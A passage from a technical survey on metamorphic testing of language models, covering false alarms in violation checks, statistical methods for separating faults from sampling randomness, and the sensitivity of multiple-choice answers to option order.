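All three studies also gave the judge a correct reference answer, whereas both outputs in a metamorphic group may be wrong. The judge in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had a task closer to metamorphic testing. It grouped five answers by meaning and scored their consistency. Two experts scored 100 of these five-answer lists and settled their differences by discussion. The judge matched their score on 66 lists and came within one point on 91. In a metamorphic test, a one-point error could decide whether a group counts as a violation.

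A larger judge may help only a little. In preliminary experiments for *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, the accuracy of models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters differed by 1.4% on average, mostly because the smaller model rejected less obvious rewordings. A second judge also helps less than it would if the two made independent mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors.

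Disagreement between judges still helps find hard cases. When the two judges in *CulturalRiddles* disagreed on whether an answer was correct, the human raters also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. A tester can send these cases to a person, but should also have someone read a sample of the cases where the judges agree, because both judges can make the same error.

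## What a violation turns out to be when people check it

Someone has to read the inputs and outputs to tell a real fault from a false alarm. Cho and colleagues did this for more than 900 violations in their LLMORPH study. They also used labelled data to see how many wrong answers their relations missed.

### Violation rates by relation and task

The catalogue of 191 relations came from a search of 1,024 papers. Cho and colleagues chose the 36 to implement by favouring relations that suit many tasks and are easy to understand, since a misunderstood relation is easy to implement wrongly. They tested a GPT-4 version from November 2023, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old.

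They drew 1,000 source inputs at random from a public dataset for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, natural language inference, sentiment analysis, and relation extraction, in which the system names the relation between two people or things in a text. Not every metamorphic relation suits every task, so the 36 metamorphic relations gave 108 combinations of relation and task. The text gives the total as 561,267 metamorphic groups, but the results tables add up to 549,548.

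The violation rate averaged 18% over the 36 relations, with a median of 15%. It ranged from 14% to 21% between models, from 12% to 32% between tasks, and from 0% to 80% between relations.

Two relations with a rate of 0% require very little. In one, a premise implies two hypotheses, and the system only has to avoid calling those hypotheses contradictory. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two entities and requires the opposite answer. For example, if the system says Anna is Ben's parent, it should say Ben is Anna's child.

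The published figures for some relations are inconsistent. The comparison with labels implies a violation rate of 95% for this swap, but the published rate is 80%. For a similar swap where the answer should stay the same, as with siblings, the implied rate is 49% and the published rate is 6%. The averages are therefore safer to rely on than the rates for single relations.

### How many wrong answers the relations caught

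The four datasets came with labels, so Cho and colleagues could check whether each source answer was correct. They sorted the groups by the result of that check and by whether the relation held:

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

These figures seem to combine the averages by relation, by task and by model. That would explain why they add up to 101% and why the violations come to 21% instead of 18%.

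The source answer was wrong in 37% of groups, and the relation caught only about 27% of these wrong answers (10 of the 37 percentage points). Weighting each task by its number of groups lowers the 27% to about 24%. When the relation missed a wrong source answer, the follow-up answer was usually wrong in a similar way. A pass therefore gives little information about the source answer, which was wrong in 34% of the groups that passed, compared with 37% of all groups.

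The results are clearer when broken down by task. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the rounded figures that Cho and colleagues published.

| Task | Groups | Violation rate | Source answer wrong | Wrong source answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 205,179 | 12% | 24% | 13% |
| Natural language inference | 200,987 | 17% | 29% | 21% |
| Sentiment analysis | 75,424 | 25% | 18% | 28% |
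| Relation extraction | 67,958 | 32% | 87% | 34% |

The 87% for relation extraction is probably far too high. The dataset lists several correct relations for each input, and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the label. David Bowie is both the singer and the author of "Space Oddity", so a model that answered "singer" would be marked wrong if the label happened to be "author". This task supplied an eighth of the groups but almost half of those with both a wrong source answer and a violated metamorphic relation. Without it, the metamorphic relations flagged about 18% of the wrong source answers.

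These rates are each for a single relation. Each task had about 27 relations, so a wrong answer that satisfied one relation may have violated another. Cho and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers satisfied every relation.

The main argument for using metamorphic tests alongside labels is the 11% of groups with a correct source answer and a violation. If the violation is real, the follow-up answer must be wrong, and a test that checked only the source answer would have missed the error. Cho and colleagues write in their introduction that metamorphic testing "identifies 11% of failures missed by traditional testing", which is easy to misread. The 11% is a share of all groups, not of failures, and it includes false alarms.

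False alarms are probably more common in this cell, where the source answer is correct, than in the other cell with violations. When a rewrite changes the meaning of a question the model answered correctly, a correct answer to the new question will differ from the first, and the group will count as a violation. In the hand check, about 38% of violations were false alarms. If the same share applied to the whole run, false alarms would make up about 8 of the 21 percentage points of violations. Spread evenly, they would leave about 7 points of real faults in this cell, but if they all fell in it, only 3 would remain.

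### Reading the violations

Cho and colleagues hand-checked three randomly chosen violations from each combination of model, task and relation, or at most 972 in total. Their results section reports 967, which is plausible if a few combinations had fewer than three, but their introduction gives 937, as does Terragni. In both versions, about 62% of the violations were real.

Three of the researchers divided the violations among themselves and judged them on a web page that showed the relation and both pairs of inputs and outputs, with the differences highlighted. Only one person seems to have judged each violation, and the study reports no agreement rate. This matters for borderline cases, such as whether a rewrite has changed the meaning of a question. The researchers also counted a wrong answer as real whether or not the model would repeat it. Cho and colleagues examined repeatability separately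 by rerunning the violating groups.

The 62% doesn't measure the share of all violations in the run that were real, because the sample gave every combination equal weight. The relation that swaps two entities produced about 1,700 violations and the one that joins two hypotheses into one produced about 30, but the sample included at most nine from each.

In a made-up example, one relation produces 9,000 violations, half of them real, and another produces 1,000, 90% of them real. Equal samples from the two would suggest that 70% of violations are real, but in the whole run only 5,400 of the 10,000 are, or 54%. The estimate would instead be too low if the relation with more violations had the higher share of real ones. Cho and colleagues sampled equally so that the relations with the most violations would not dominate, which is reasonable for comparing relations. To estimate the share for a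 whole run, a tester should weight each relation's share by the number of violations it produced.

In their later paper on the tool, Cho and colleagues report false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. These rates are imprecise because each combination of relation and task had at most nine violations. Even if none of the nine is a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

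The same problem affects the three relations that Cho and colleagues recommend for having many violations and few false alarms. These are inserting words, swapping two entities in a one-way relationship, and putting nouns and adjectives in capitals, which should strengthen the sentiment. Cho and colleagues applied the last two to only one task each, so at most nine checked violations support each of those two recommendations.

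### What caused the false alarms

Cho and colleagues sorted the false alarms by cause. They don't give a percentage for every cause, but their text supports the following breakdown:

| Cause | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| The edit changed the input too much or too little | "capital" became "apitpul" | The most common cause overall |
| The comparator missed that both answers declined to answer | "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning | 31% of false alarms in question answering |
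| Both answers were correct but named different relations | "son" and "successor" | 24% of false alarms in relation extraction |
| The comparator made some other mistake | Two answers with the same meaning scored too low | None in natural language inference, few in sentiment analysis |
| The relation made no sense for the input | A change of tense | One violation |

A small remainder had other causes, such as an empty output. Question answering and relation extraction, the two tasks with free-form answers, had the most false alarms. The share of real faults was similar for all three models.

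That share could still fall with a much better model, because most bad rewrites stay bad whichever model answers them. Suppose a test reports 100 violations, of which 62 are real and 38 are false alarms. If a new model makes half as many real errors on the same groups and the 38 false alarms remain, the test reports 69 violations, and 55% of them are false alarms. A set of relations that was good enough for an older model may therefore need better rewrites and comparators for a newer one.

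### How this compares with earlier studies

Cho and colleagues compared their results with the false-alarm rates in 15 earlier papers on metamorphic testing of language systems. Most of these papers give a range because the rate varied between experiments.

| System tested | Papers | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Papers that never reached 38% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 8 | 0% | 57% | 5 |
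| Question answering | 4 | 0% | 38% | 3 |
| Other language tasks | 3 | 0% | 20% | 3 |

They call their own rate comparable to these, and Terragni concludes that language models "do not make this problem worse". The figures support this only weakly, because the average of 38% is above the highest rate in 11 of the 15 papers and below it in only two.

Language models may not be the cause of the higher rate, though. More than half of the earlier papers tested translation, which Cho and colleagues did not. They also applied some relations to tasks the relations weren't designed for, and gave the rewriting model the same generic examples for every task. A relation and rewriting prompt designed for one task would probably produce fewer false alarms.

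### Checks on newer models

There appears to be no comparable hand check of models from 2025 or 2026 on the tasks that Cho and colleagues tested. For logic puzzles, there is a partial check in *LGMT* (2026), in which Zhou, Li and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o4-mini. Each puzzle gives some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The researchers rewrote the logical formulas behind the puzzles into equivalent ones and had a language model translate these into English. The violation rates ranged from 21% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29% for DeepSeek Reasoner.

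Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations. GPT-5.4 screened them for rewrites that had changed the meaning and flagged 54. People checked those 54 and confirmed that four had changed the meaning. In one other case, the software had misread the model's answer, so five violations, or about 1.4% of the sample, were false alarms.

A low false-alarm rate is plausible here because the transformations are exact in logic and the answers are fixed labels. But 1.4% is closer to a minimum than an estimate, since people didn't verify the other 306 violations. If GPT-5.4 missed a changed meaning in one in ten of those, the rate would be about 10%.

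Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, also used human judges, but to assess the rewritten inputs instead of the violations. They tested small, older classifiers with at most about 500 million parameters. An automatic filter checked each rewrite for two-way entailment and fluency, and the judges then found that most of the rewrites that passed had kept their label.

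Even when most rewrites are valid, many reported violations can be false alarms, because invalid rewrites are more likely to change the output. Suppose 950 of 1,000 rewrites are valid, and the system wrongly changes its answer on 5% of those, or about 48. If it also rightly changes its answer on all 50 invalid rewrites, about half of the reported violations are false alarms.

One of Chen and Besenk's examples for a sentiment classifier is a bad rewrite that changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". It would be sensible for the classifier to change its answer from positive to negative. Chen and Besenk count a changed prediction as a "verified failure" if the rewrite passes the automatic filter, so the term doesn't mean that a person has confirmed the fault.

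The logic puzzles also had labels, so the number of missed errors can be worked out the same way as for LLMORPH. Depending on the model, the relations flagged between 29% and 50% of the wrong source answers. These rates are better than the 27% in the older study, but for five of the six models, most wrong answers still passed.

The same data show why a falling violation rate can be misleading. Terragni advises teams to rerun their relations whenever the model or prompt changes and track the violation rate. When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-5.2's prompt, its violation rate fell from 27% to 19%. Part of this was a real improvement, since the share of groups with two correct answers rose from 57% to 63%. But the share in which both answers were wrong and the relation still held also rose, from 16% to 18%, and accuracy on the source puzzles improved by only 2 percentage points.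 A team tracking only the violation rate would have overestimated the improvement. Labelling even a small, fixed sample of source inputs would help the team notice the discrepancy.

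## Separating faults from random variation in generation

Random sampling can also cause a violation, even when the rewrite is faithful and the comparator is right. Suppose a shop's AI assistant has to say whether a complaint asks for a refund, and it answers "yes" 90% of the time for both a complaint and its paraphrase. If we sample one answer for each version, the two agree when both are "yes" (0.9²) or both are "no" (0.1²). They disagree the other 18% of the time (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²), and each disagreement counts as a violation even though the paraphrase didn't change how often the assistant says "yes".

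Each of these disagreements contains a wrong answer, but the fault is instability, which the tester could have found by repeating the original complaint. Making the assistant less sensitive to wording would not fix the instability.

### Baseline disagreement

A tester can measure this instability by running the same input twice and counting how often the answers differ. For a yes/no question, let p be the rate of "yes" for the source input and q the rate for the follow-up input. The source disagrees with itself at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and the follow-up at 2q(1 − q). The two inputs disagree with each other at this rate:

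p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are the average of the two self-disagreement rates, and only (p − q)² comes from a difference between the inputs. If the paraphrase lowers the rate of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the average self-disagreement is 33% and the violation rate is 42%. A drop of 30 points therefore raises the violation rate only 9 points above the average self-disagreement. Running each input once would also miss the problem 58% of the time.

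LLMORPH's results include a baseline of this kind. One of the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues ran leaves the input unchanged and requires an equivalent output. Its violation rate was 10% over 11,206 groups. The rate was 11% for adding an irrelevant sentence and 17% for paraphrasing, so most of those violations may have come from the models' ordinary inconsistency, and the 11% rate is weak evidence that irrelevant sentences confuse a model. The comparison is rough because the relations covered somewhat different mixtures of tasks.

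### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero the model picks the most probable token, but its outputs can still differ between runs. Cho and colleagues note that some models may choose at random between tokens with equal scores. Zheng and colleagues attribute further variation to the software and hardware that run the model.

One such cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs millions of such additions for each token, and the server may group them differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. The effect is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the reply then continues from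 a different token.

Temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of an edit. If a paraphrase moves the probability of "yes" from 51% to 49%, the answer changes from "yes" to "no" on nearly every run, while at temperature 1 the two sets of answers would look almost the same. If the assistant runs at temperature zero, customers will see that change, so the test should report it. If it runs at a higher temperature, the tester should use that temperature. The same applies to the random seed. Fixing it makes a test easier to repeat but examines only one of the many outcomes that customers will get.

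Agents can also vary for other reasons, such as a search tool returning different results an hour later. A provider may update the model halfway through a test. If the tester ran all the source inputs before the update and all the follow-up inputs after it, the update will look like an effect of the edit. Alternating source and follow-up inputs avoids this. If a provider stores its replies and reuses them for identical requests, the system will look more consistent than it is.

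### Comparing distributions instead of answers

Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing in 2007 for programs with random output. In their approach, the relation constrains the distributions of the outputs, and a hypothesis test replaces the equality check. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, sets out the steps:

1. Transform the source input into a follow-up input.
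2. Run the program N times on each, alternating between them.
3. Test the hypothesis that the two sets of outputs have the same mean.
4. If the test rejects the hypothesis, report a likely fault. Otherwise, report a pass.

Guderlei and Mayer used a program that computes the inverse of the normal distribution function. Yoo tested simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution at random to avoid getting stuck. The search had to choose features for a program's next release within a budget. Reordering the candidate features shouldn't change how good the chosen set is, so Yoo compared the scores with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than the other.

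Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues (2007) observe in *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* that testers had applied statistical tests to randomized programs only where theory supplied values for the output distribution. The metamorphic version of these tests needs no such values because it compares two samples from the same program. This suits language models, since nobody can derive how often an assistant ought to answer "yes" to an ambiguous complaint.

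The statistical hypothesis has to match the relation. A test that compares only means would miss the difference if the assistant gives one complaint a sentiment score of 0.5 every time but gives its paraphrase 0 half the time and 1 the other half. For labels, the tester can compare how often each label occurs. For a directional relation, a one-sided test checks whether the rate or score moved in the required direction.

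For free text, the tester can take the average similarity between answers to the same input, subtract the average similarity between answers to different inputs, and use the difference as the test statistic. A permutation test then randomly shuffles all the answers between the two inputs several thousand times and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original. If a model judge compares the answers, its verdicts may also vary, so it is worth having it judge some pairs repeatedly.

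*Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a literature review, points out that a statistical oracle can be wrong and can't decide whether a single test case has passed. Such an oracle can show that the assistant answers the paraphrase differently overall, but not which individual answers differ because of the paraphrase.

### A worked example with many relations

Suppose the assistant answers "yes" in 18 of 20 runs on the original complaint and in 11 of 20 on the paraphrase. Fisher's exact test holds the totals fixed at 29 "yes" and 11 "no" and calculates how often randomly dividing these answers between the two inputs would give a split at least this uneven. The two-sided p-value is about 0.031, so this comparison, taken alone, is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

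But a tester with 36 relations runs 36 such tests. If the assistant satisfies every relation and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 can be as high as 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶). The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 36 ≈ 0.0014. The p-value for the difference between 18 and 11 is far above this threshold. With twice as many runs and the same rates, 36 of 40 and 22 of 40, the p-value is about 0.0009, so the paraphrase relation fails.

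The tester has to choose the number of runs before looking at the results. A tester who checks after every batch and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will have a false alarm rate above 5%, roughly 14% with five equally spaced checks.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes sense if a single violation blocks a release. If the violations go to a person for review, it is often better to limit the expected share of false alarms among them, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this as follows:

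1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the second with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and report that relation and all those before it.

With 36 relations, the p-value of 0.031 would qualify if at least 22 others were as small or smaller, since the limit for the 23rd smallest is 0.032. The procedure becomes more lenient when there are many real differences. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests that are dependent in certain ways.

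None of these corrections removes the false alarms caused by bad rewrites, which can produce tiny p-values because the outputs really do differ.

### How many runs, and on how many inputs

The number of runs depends mostly on how small a difference the tester wants to detect. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a standard formula for comparing two versions of an agent, which works equally well for a source input and its follow-up:

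n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

In the formula, n is the number of runs of each input, α is the permitted rate of false alarms, and β is the permitted rate of missed differences. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for α = 5% and 1.282 for β = 10%. The table applies the formula to an assistant that answers "yes" to the source input 90% of the time.

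| Rate of "yes" for the follow-up | Runs needed of each input |
|---|---|
| 80% | 215 |
| 70% | 65 |
| 55% | 24 |

These figures apply to a single pair of inputs and a single one-sided test. A stricter threshold for 36 relations raises them.

Running one complaint more times gives no information about other complaints. Suppose a tester runs 50 complaints and their paraphrases 20 times each. Paraphrasing changes the answer from "yes" in every run to "no" in every run for three complaints, and changes nothing for the other 47. Pooling the runs might give 900 "yes" answers out of 1,000 for the originals and 840 out of 1,000 for the paraphrases, with a p-value of about 0.0001.

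That p-value is calculated as if the 2,000 runs were independent, but the whole difference comes from three of the 50 complaints. The assistant clearly violated the relation on those three. But the 95% interval for the share of all such complaints it would get wrong is about 1% to 17%, and a thousand more runs of the same complaints would not narrow it.

The tester should therefore treat each source input, with all its follow-ups and repeated runs, as one cluster. The tester can either calculate one result for each source input and analyse those 50 results, or resample whole clusters when estimating uncertainty. Pooling can also hide violations, because a change from "yes" to "no" on one complaint cancels the reverse change on another. Clustering matters for LLMORPH too, since its half a million groups seem to derive from only about 4,000 source inputs.

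### When the test finds no difference

A p-value above the threshold doesn't show that the relation holds. If the assistant answers "yes" in 18 of 20 runs on the original and in 15 of 20 on the paraphrase, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.41. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a rise of about 9 percentage points to a drop of about 38, so the result is compatible both with no effect and with a paraphrase that changes a third of the answers. If every nonsignificant result counts as a pass, a tester can get more passes by doing fewer runs, because small samples often miss real differences.

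An equivalence test starts from the assumption that there is a meaningful difference. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless in practice, such as 10 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. Rejecting it takes two one-sided tests, one for each direction. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie wholly within the margin.

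Demonstrating equivalence takes many more runs. If the true rate is 90% for both inputs, the tester needs about 195 runs of each to have a 90% chance of showing that the rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. The tester also has to choose a margin that suits the application. A 10-point change may be tolerable when the assistant sorts complaints for staff to read, but not when it issues refunds itself.

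### Repeating the LLMORPH violations

Cho and colleagues tested repeatability by taking the 99,099 groups that had violated their relation on the first run and running each nine more times with the same inputs. Of these groups, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that "LLM flakiness is not a major concern" and suggest that a few runs may be enough to detect violations reliably.

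However, 38% of the groups failed in half of the ten runs or fewer, and 8% never failed again after the first. Every group failed in the first run because Cho and colleagues selected only groups that had. Excluding that run, their distribution implies that the average group failed about 61% of its reruns, so a developer who reran one of these groups once would not reproduce the violation about 39% of the time.

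Cho and colleagues did not rerun the groups that had passed, because of the cost, but their results allow an estimate of how many would fail on a second run. If the models did not change between runs, the two runs are interchangeable, so on average as many groups should go from passing to failing as from failing to passing. About 39,000 of the failing groups would pass on a second run, so a similar number of passing groups, roughly 9% of them, would fail.

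Flakiness is therefore minor when the results are used to estimate the overall violation rate, which should stay close to 18% from one run to the next because about as many violations appear as disappear. The list of violations is much less stable, with almost two in five entries replaced. Developers who use the list to decide what to fix need repeated runs, and so do testers who treat a passing group as evidence that the system handles that input well.

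Repeating the violations doesn't separate real faults from false alarms either. Among the violations that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. Keeping only the violations that failed every time would leave the share of real faults at about 60%, almost the same as before.

The two figures are similar, but the kinds of false alarm behind them behave very differently. When a bad rewrite caused the false alarm, 46% of cases failed on every run, because a question whose meaning has changed gets a different answer from the original each time. When the comparator had failed to match two ways of saying "unknown", no case failed on every run, because the model eventually worded both answers alike. Repeating the test therefore removes the second kind of false alarm fairly well, but it makes bad rewrites look like the most reliable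 findings.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

With limited runs, a tester often can't tell whether a system is good enough. AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's tool for checking whether an agent has become worse after a change, therefore includes an "inconclusive" verdict. It runs the agent repeatedly on a task and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. By default, a person makes the release decision when the verdict is inconclusive.

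In Bhardwaj's example, the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of runs. After 50 runs, the interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, but becomes a pass after 200, when the lower end of the interval is just above 85%.

The pass threshold for a metamorphic test has to allow for how often answers differ when the same input is repeated. Suppose each trial runs the refund complaint and its paraphrase once and passes if the answers match. An assistant that answers "yes" to each 90% of the time will pass only 82% of trials on average. With a threshold of 85%, it would fail the test given enough trials, even though the paraphrase has no effect. It is safer to compare the violation rate with the rate for repeated identical inputs, or with the rate for the previous version of the system.

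When comparing versions, AgentAssay reports a failure only if the observed drop in the pass rate is both statistically significant and at least a chosen size, such as 10 points. The minimum size stops trivial differences from blocking a release. But Bhardwaj also claims that, with enough runs, the rule detects a true drop of exactly 10 points at least 90% of the time. It can't, because sampling error will make the observed drop smaller than 10 points in about half of such cases. A tester who wants to detect 10-point drops reliably needs to set the minimum below 10 points.

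### Stopping early

AgentAssay uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to reduce the number of runs it needs. Unlike repeated checks of an ordinary p-value, the test accounts for looking at the results after every run. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) had already named it as one way to decide when enough follow-up tests have passed.

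Suppose a pass rate of 90% is acceptable, 80% is not, and the permitted error rates are again 5% and 10%. The test keeps a running total that starts at zero:

- Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.118, because successes are slightly less likely at the lower rate.
- Each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, because failures are twice as likely at the lower rate.
- The verdict is "pass" when the total reaches −2.25 and "fail" when it reaches 2.89. Until then, testing continues.

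Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. One failure cancels about six successes. By Bhardwaj's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. (His worked example gives 34 runs for the 80% case, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The average rises to about 80 runs if the true rate is near 85%, and a single test can take far longer, so AgentAssay lets the user set a maximum.

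Savings matter because agents can be expensive to run. Bhardwaj estimates that a suite of 50 tasks with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 per check, if a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. His own experiments used much cheaper tasks in online shopping, customer support and coding, at a third of a cent or less per run on average. They compared several methods on four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

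| Method | Average runs per check | Average cost per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test with behavioural fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| Full system, including stored runs | 0 | $0 | 94% |

Bhardwaj stresses that the sequential test cut the number of runs by a consistent 78% across models and tasks. The reduction was consistent because the agents succeeded in every run, so the test always stopped after 22 successes. It would need more runs for agents that sometimes fail, which are the ones that need testing.

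A perfect pass rate also explains the two zeros in the last column, since there was no drop to detect. The fingerprints summarise each run as 14 numbers, such as how often the agent called each tool and how long its answer was, and a statistical test compares the averages of two sets of runs. The test could reveal changes that a pass rate misses, such as an agent taking twice as many steps to reach the same result. However, Bhardwaj was still preparing the experiments with deliberate regressions. Without a known change to find, the 86% can't be distinguished from a rate of false alarms.

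The full system costs nothing to run because it analyses stored records of earlier runs. Bhardwaj points out that a new version of an agent has no stored runs, so checking it for regressions still costs money. He lists metamorphic relations among the tests that need no new runs, but this is true only if the records already include both inputs of each group. A shop's records, for example, will contain a customer's complaint but seldom a faithful paraphrase of it.

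## Changing the order of options, examples and premises

A few lines of code can reorder a list without changing its words. If the list has no natural order, the answer should not depend on how the items are arranged. This invariance relation applies to the options in a multiple-choice question, the worked examples in a prompt, the premises of an argument and the answers that a model judge compares. It also applies to the tools offered to an agent and the passages that a search returns.

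### Letters and contents

Shuffling a multiple-choice question moves the contents of the options while the letters stay in place. Let z(π) be the content that the system chooses when the options appear in order π. The relation is:

z(π) = z(π′) for any two orders π and π′

If reordering the options moves the chosen content from A to C, the chosen letter must also change from A to C. The comparator therefore has to translate each letter back into its content before comparing answers. A comparator that matched letters would report correct behaviour as a violation and pass a system that always answers "A".

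In one example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked a small model, Phi-3-mini, which type of energy a radiator gives off. They rotated the options, moving each one down a place and the last one to the top.

| A | B | C | D | Model's letter | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heat | light | solar | electrical | A | heat |
| electrical | heat | light | solar | A | electrical |
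| solar | electrical | heat | light | A | solar |
| light | solar | electrical | heat | A | light |

The original answer was correct, but all three follow-up answers violate the relation. Suppose a model picks the same letter on every question in a test whose correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. It scores 25% in the original order and after each rotation, since the correct answers remain evenly spread. Its violation rate is 100%, but comparing accuracy across the orders would not detect this.

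A question "flips" if the chosen content changes in any of the tested orders. When a question has exactly one correct option, a flip over four rotations means at least one of the four answers is wrong. A system that flips on 40% of questions must therefore get at least 10% of its answers wrong, which the tester can work out without labels. The real error rate may be much higher, because a system that chooses the same wrong option every time satisfies the relation. High accuracy also limits the flip rate, as Ok and colleagues point out. A system with 95% accuracy over the rotations can flip on at most 20% of four-option questions.

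### Four rotations or all 24 orders

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, five in 120 and ten in more than 3.6 million. Testing only the rotations of a list takes one run per option, so 1,000 four-option questions take 4,000 runs instead of the 24,000 needed to test every order.

The four rotations pair each option's content with each letter once, which is enough to expose a simple preference for one letter. But they keep the options in the same cyclic order. In the table above, "light" follows "heat" in every row except the last, where "heat" ends the list and "light" starts it. Rotations therefore can't show whether a model changes its answer when "light" comes immediately before "heat".

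Ok and colleagues ran eight open models in all 24 orders on four benchmarks. The average flip rate was 37.7% over the rotations and 47.2% over all orders. About one in ten of the questions that were stable under rotation flipped under another set of four orders that was balanced in the same way. The two flip rates ranked the combinations of model and benchmark almost identically, so rotations are good enough for comparing models, but they are less reliable for deciding whether a particular question is stable. A reported flip rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many orders were tested.

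### The measurements of 2023

Two studies from 2023 measured the size of the effect in the models of the time. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) used the correct answers to find the orders that raised or lowered a model's accuracy most. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy without worked examples.

| Test | Options | Original order | Worst orders | Best orders |
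|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% | 84.2% | 97.3% |
| Commonsense questions | 5 | 84.3% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| High-school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% | 48.3% | 90.1% |
| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% | 53.4% | 78.2% |
| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% | 27.0% | 80.0% |

If the order is chosen separately for each question, the gap between the last two columns is the share of questions that GPT-4 got right in one order and wrong in another. The gap ranges from 13 to 53 percentage points, and it reached 74 for InstructGPT, an older model. Users should expect a smaller loss than this, because no ordinary exam puts every question in its worst order.

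Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the order of options affects a model's answer when the model is uncertain between two or three of them. One of their examples asks what most items in retail stores are "even when they are on sale", with "overpriced" and "expensive" among the options. Both answers are defensible, so a correct model needn't satisfy the relation here, and a flip may reflect a bad question instead of a faulty model. Later data from Ok and colleagues support the role of uncertainty. They measured the gap in probability between a model's top two options in the original order. If we pick one question whose answer flipped and one whose answer didn't, the first has the narrower gap about 85% of the time.

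The other study, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), is by a different team from the 2026 survey. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models and moved all the correct answers to one letter. Llama-30B scored 68.2% when every correct answer was at A, 3 points above GPT-3.5, but 41.2% when every correct answer was at D, 20 points below GPT-3.5.

### A preference for a letter or for a position

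Rotation can't show whether a model prefers the letter A or the first place in the list, because the first option is always labelled A. The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues separated the two preferences in two experiments. In one, the letters appeared in a random order, such as B, D, A, C, so no letter was tied to a position. In the other, the options had no letters and the model had to choose the content directly.

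They measured bias by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was at A, B, C or D, and taking the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5 on the MMLU benchmark, the standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that a preference for letters was the main cause of the bias. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had blamed position, but they hadn't tested the options without letters.

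The evidence is weaker for some other models. Without letters, a clear bias remained in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, and bias rose slightly in two Llama 2 models on some tests. For the open models, removing the letters also meant comparing the probabilities of whole options, adjusted for length, instead of the probabilities of four letters. Some of the difference may come from that change.

More generally, a tester should read the answer the same way the application does. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that much of this research used only first-token probabilities, and asks whether the written answers of instruction-tuned models are equally sensitive.

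### Estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, doesn't need to know whether the cause is letter or position. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two numbers:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content beside that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for the letter whatever the content beside it, and the belief is what the model would assign to the content without that preference. PriDe works as follows:

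1. Take a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and run all their rotations.
2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every content has appeared once beside every letter, so the contents affect all the letters equally and only the prior makes the averages differ.
3. Convert the averages back into probabilities that add up to 1, and average these priors over the sampled questions.
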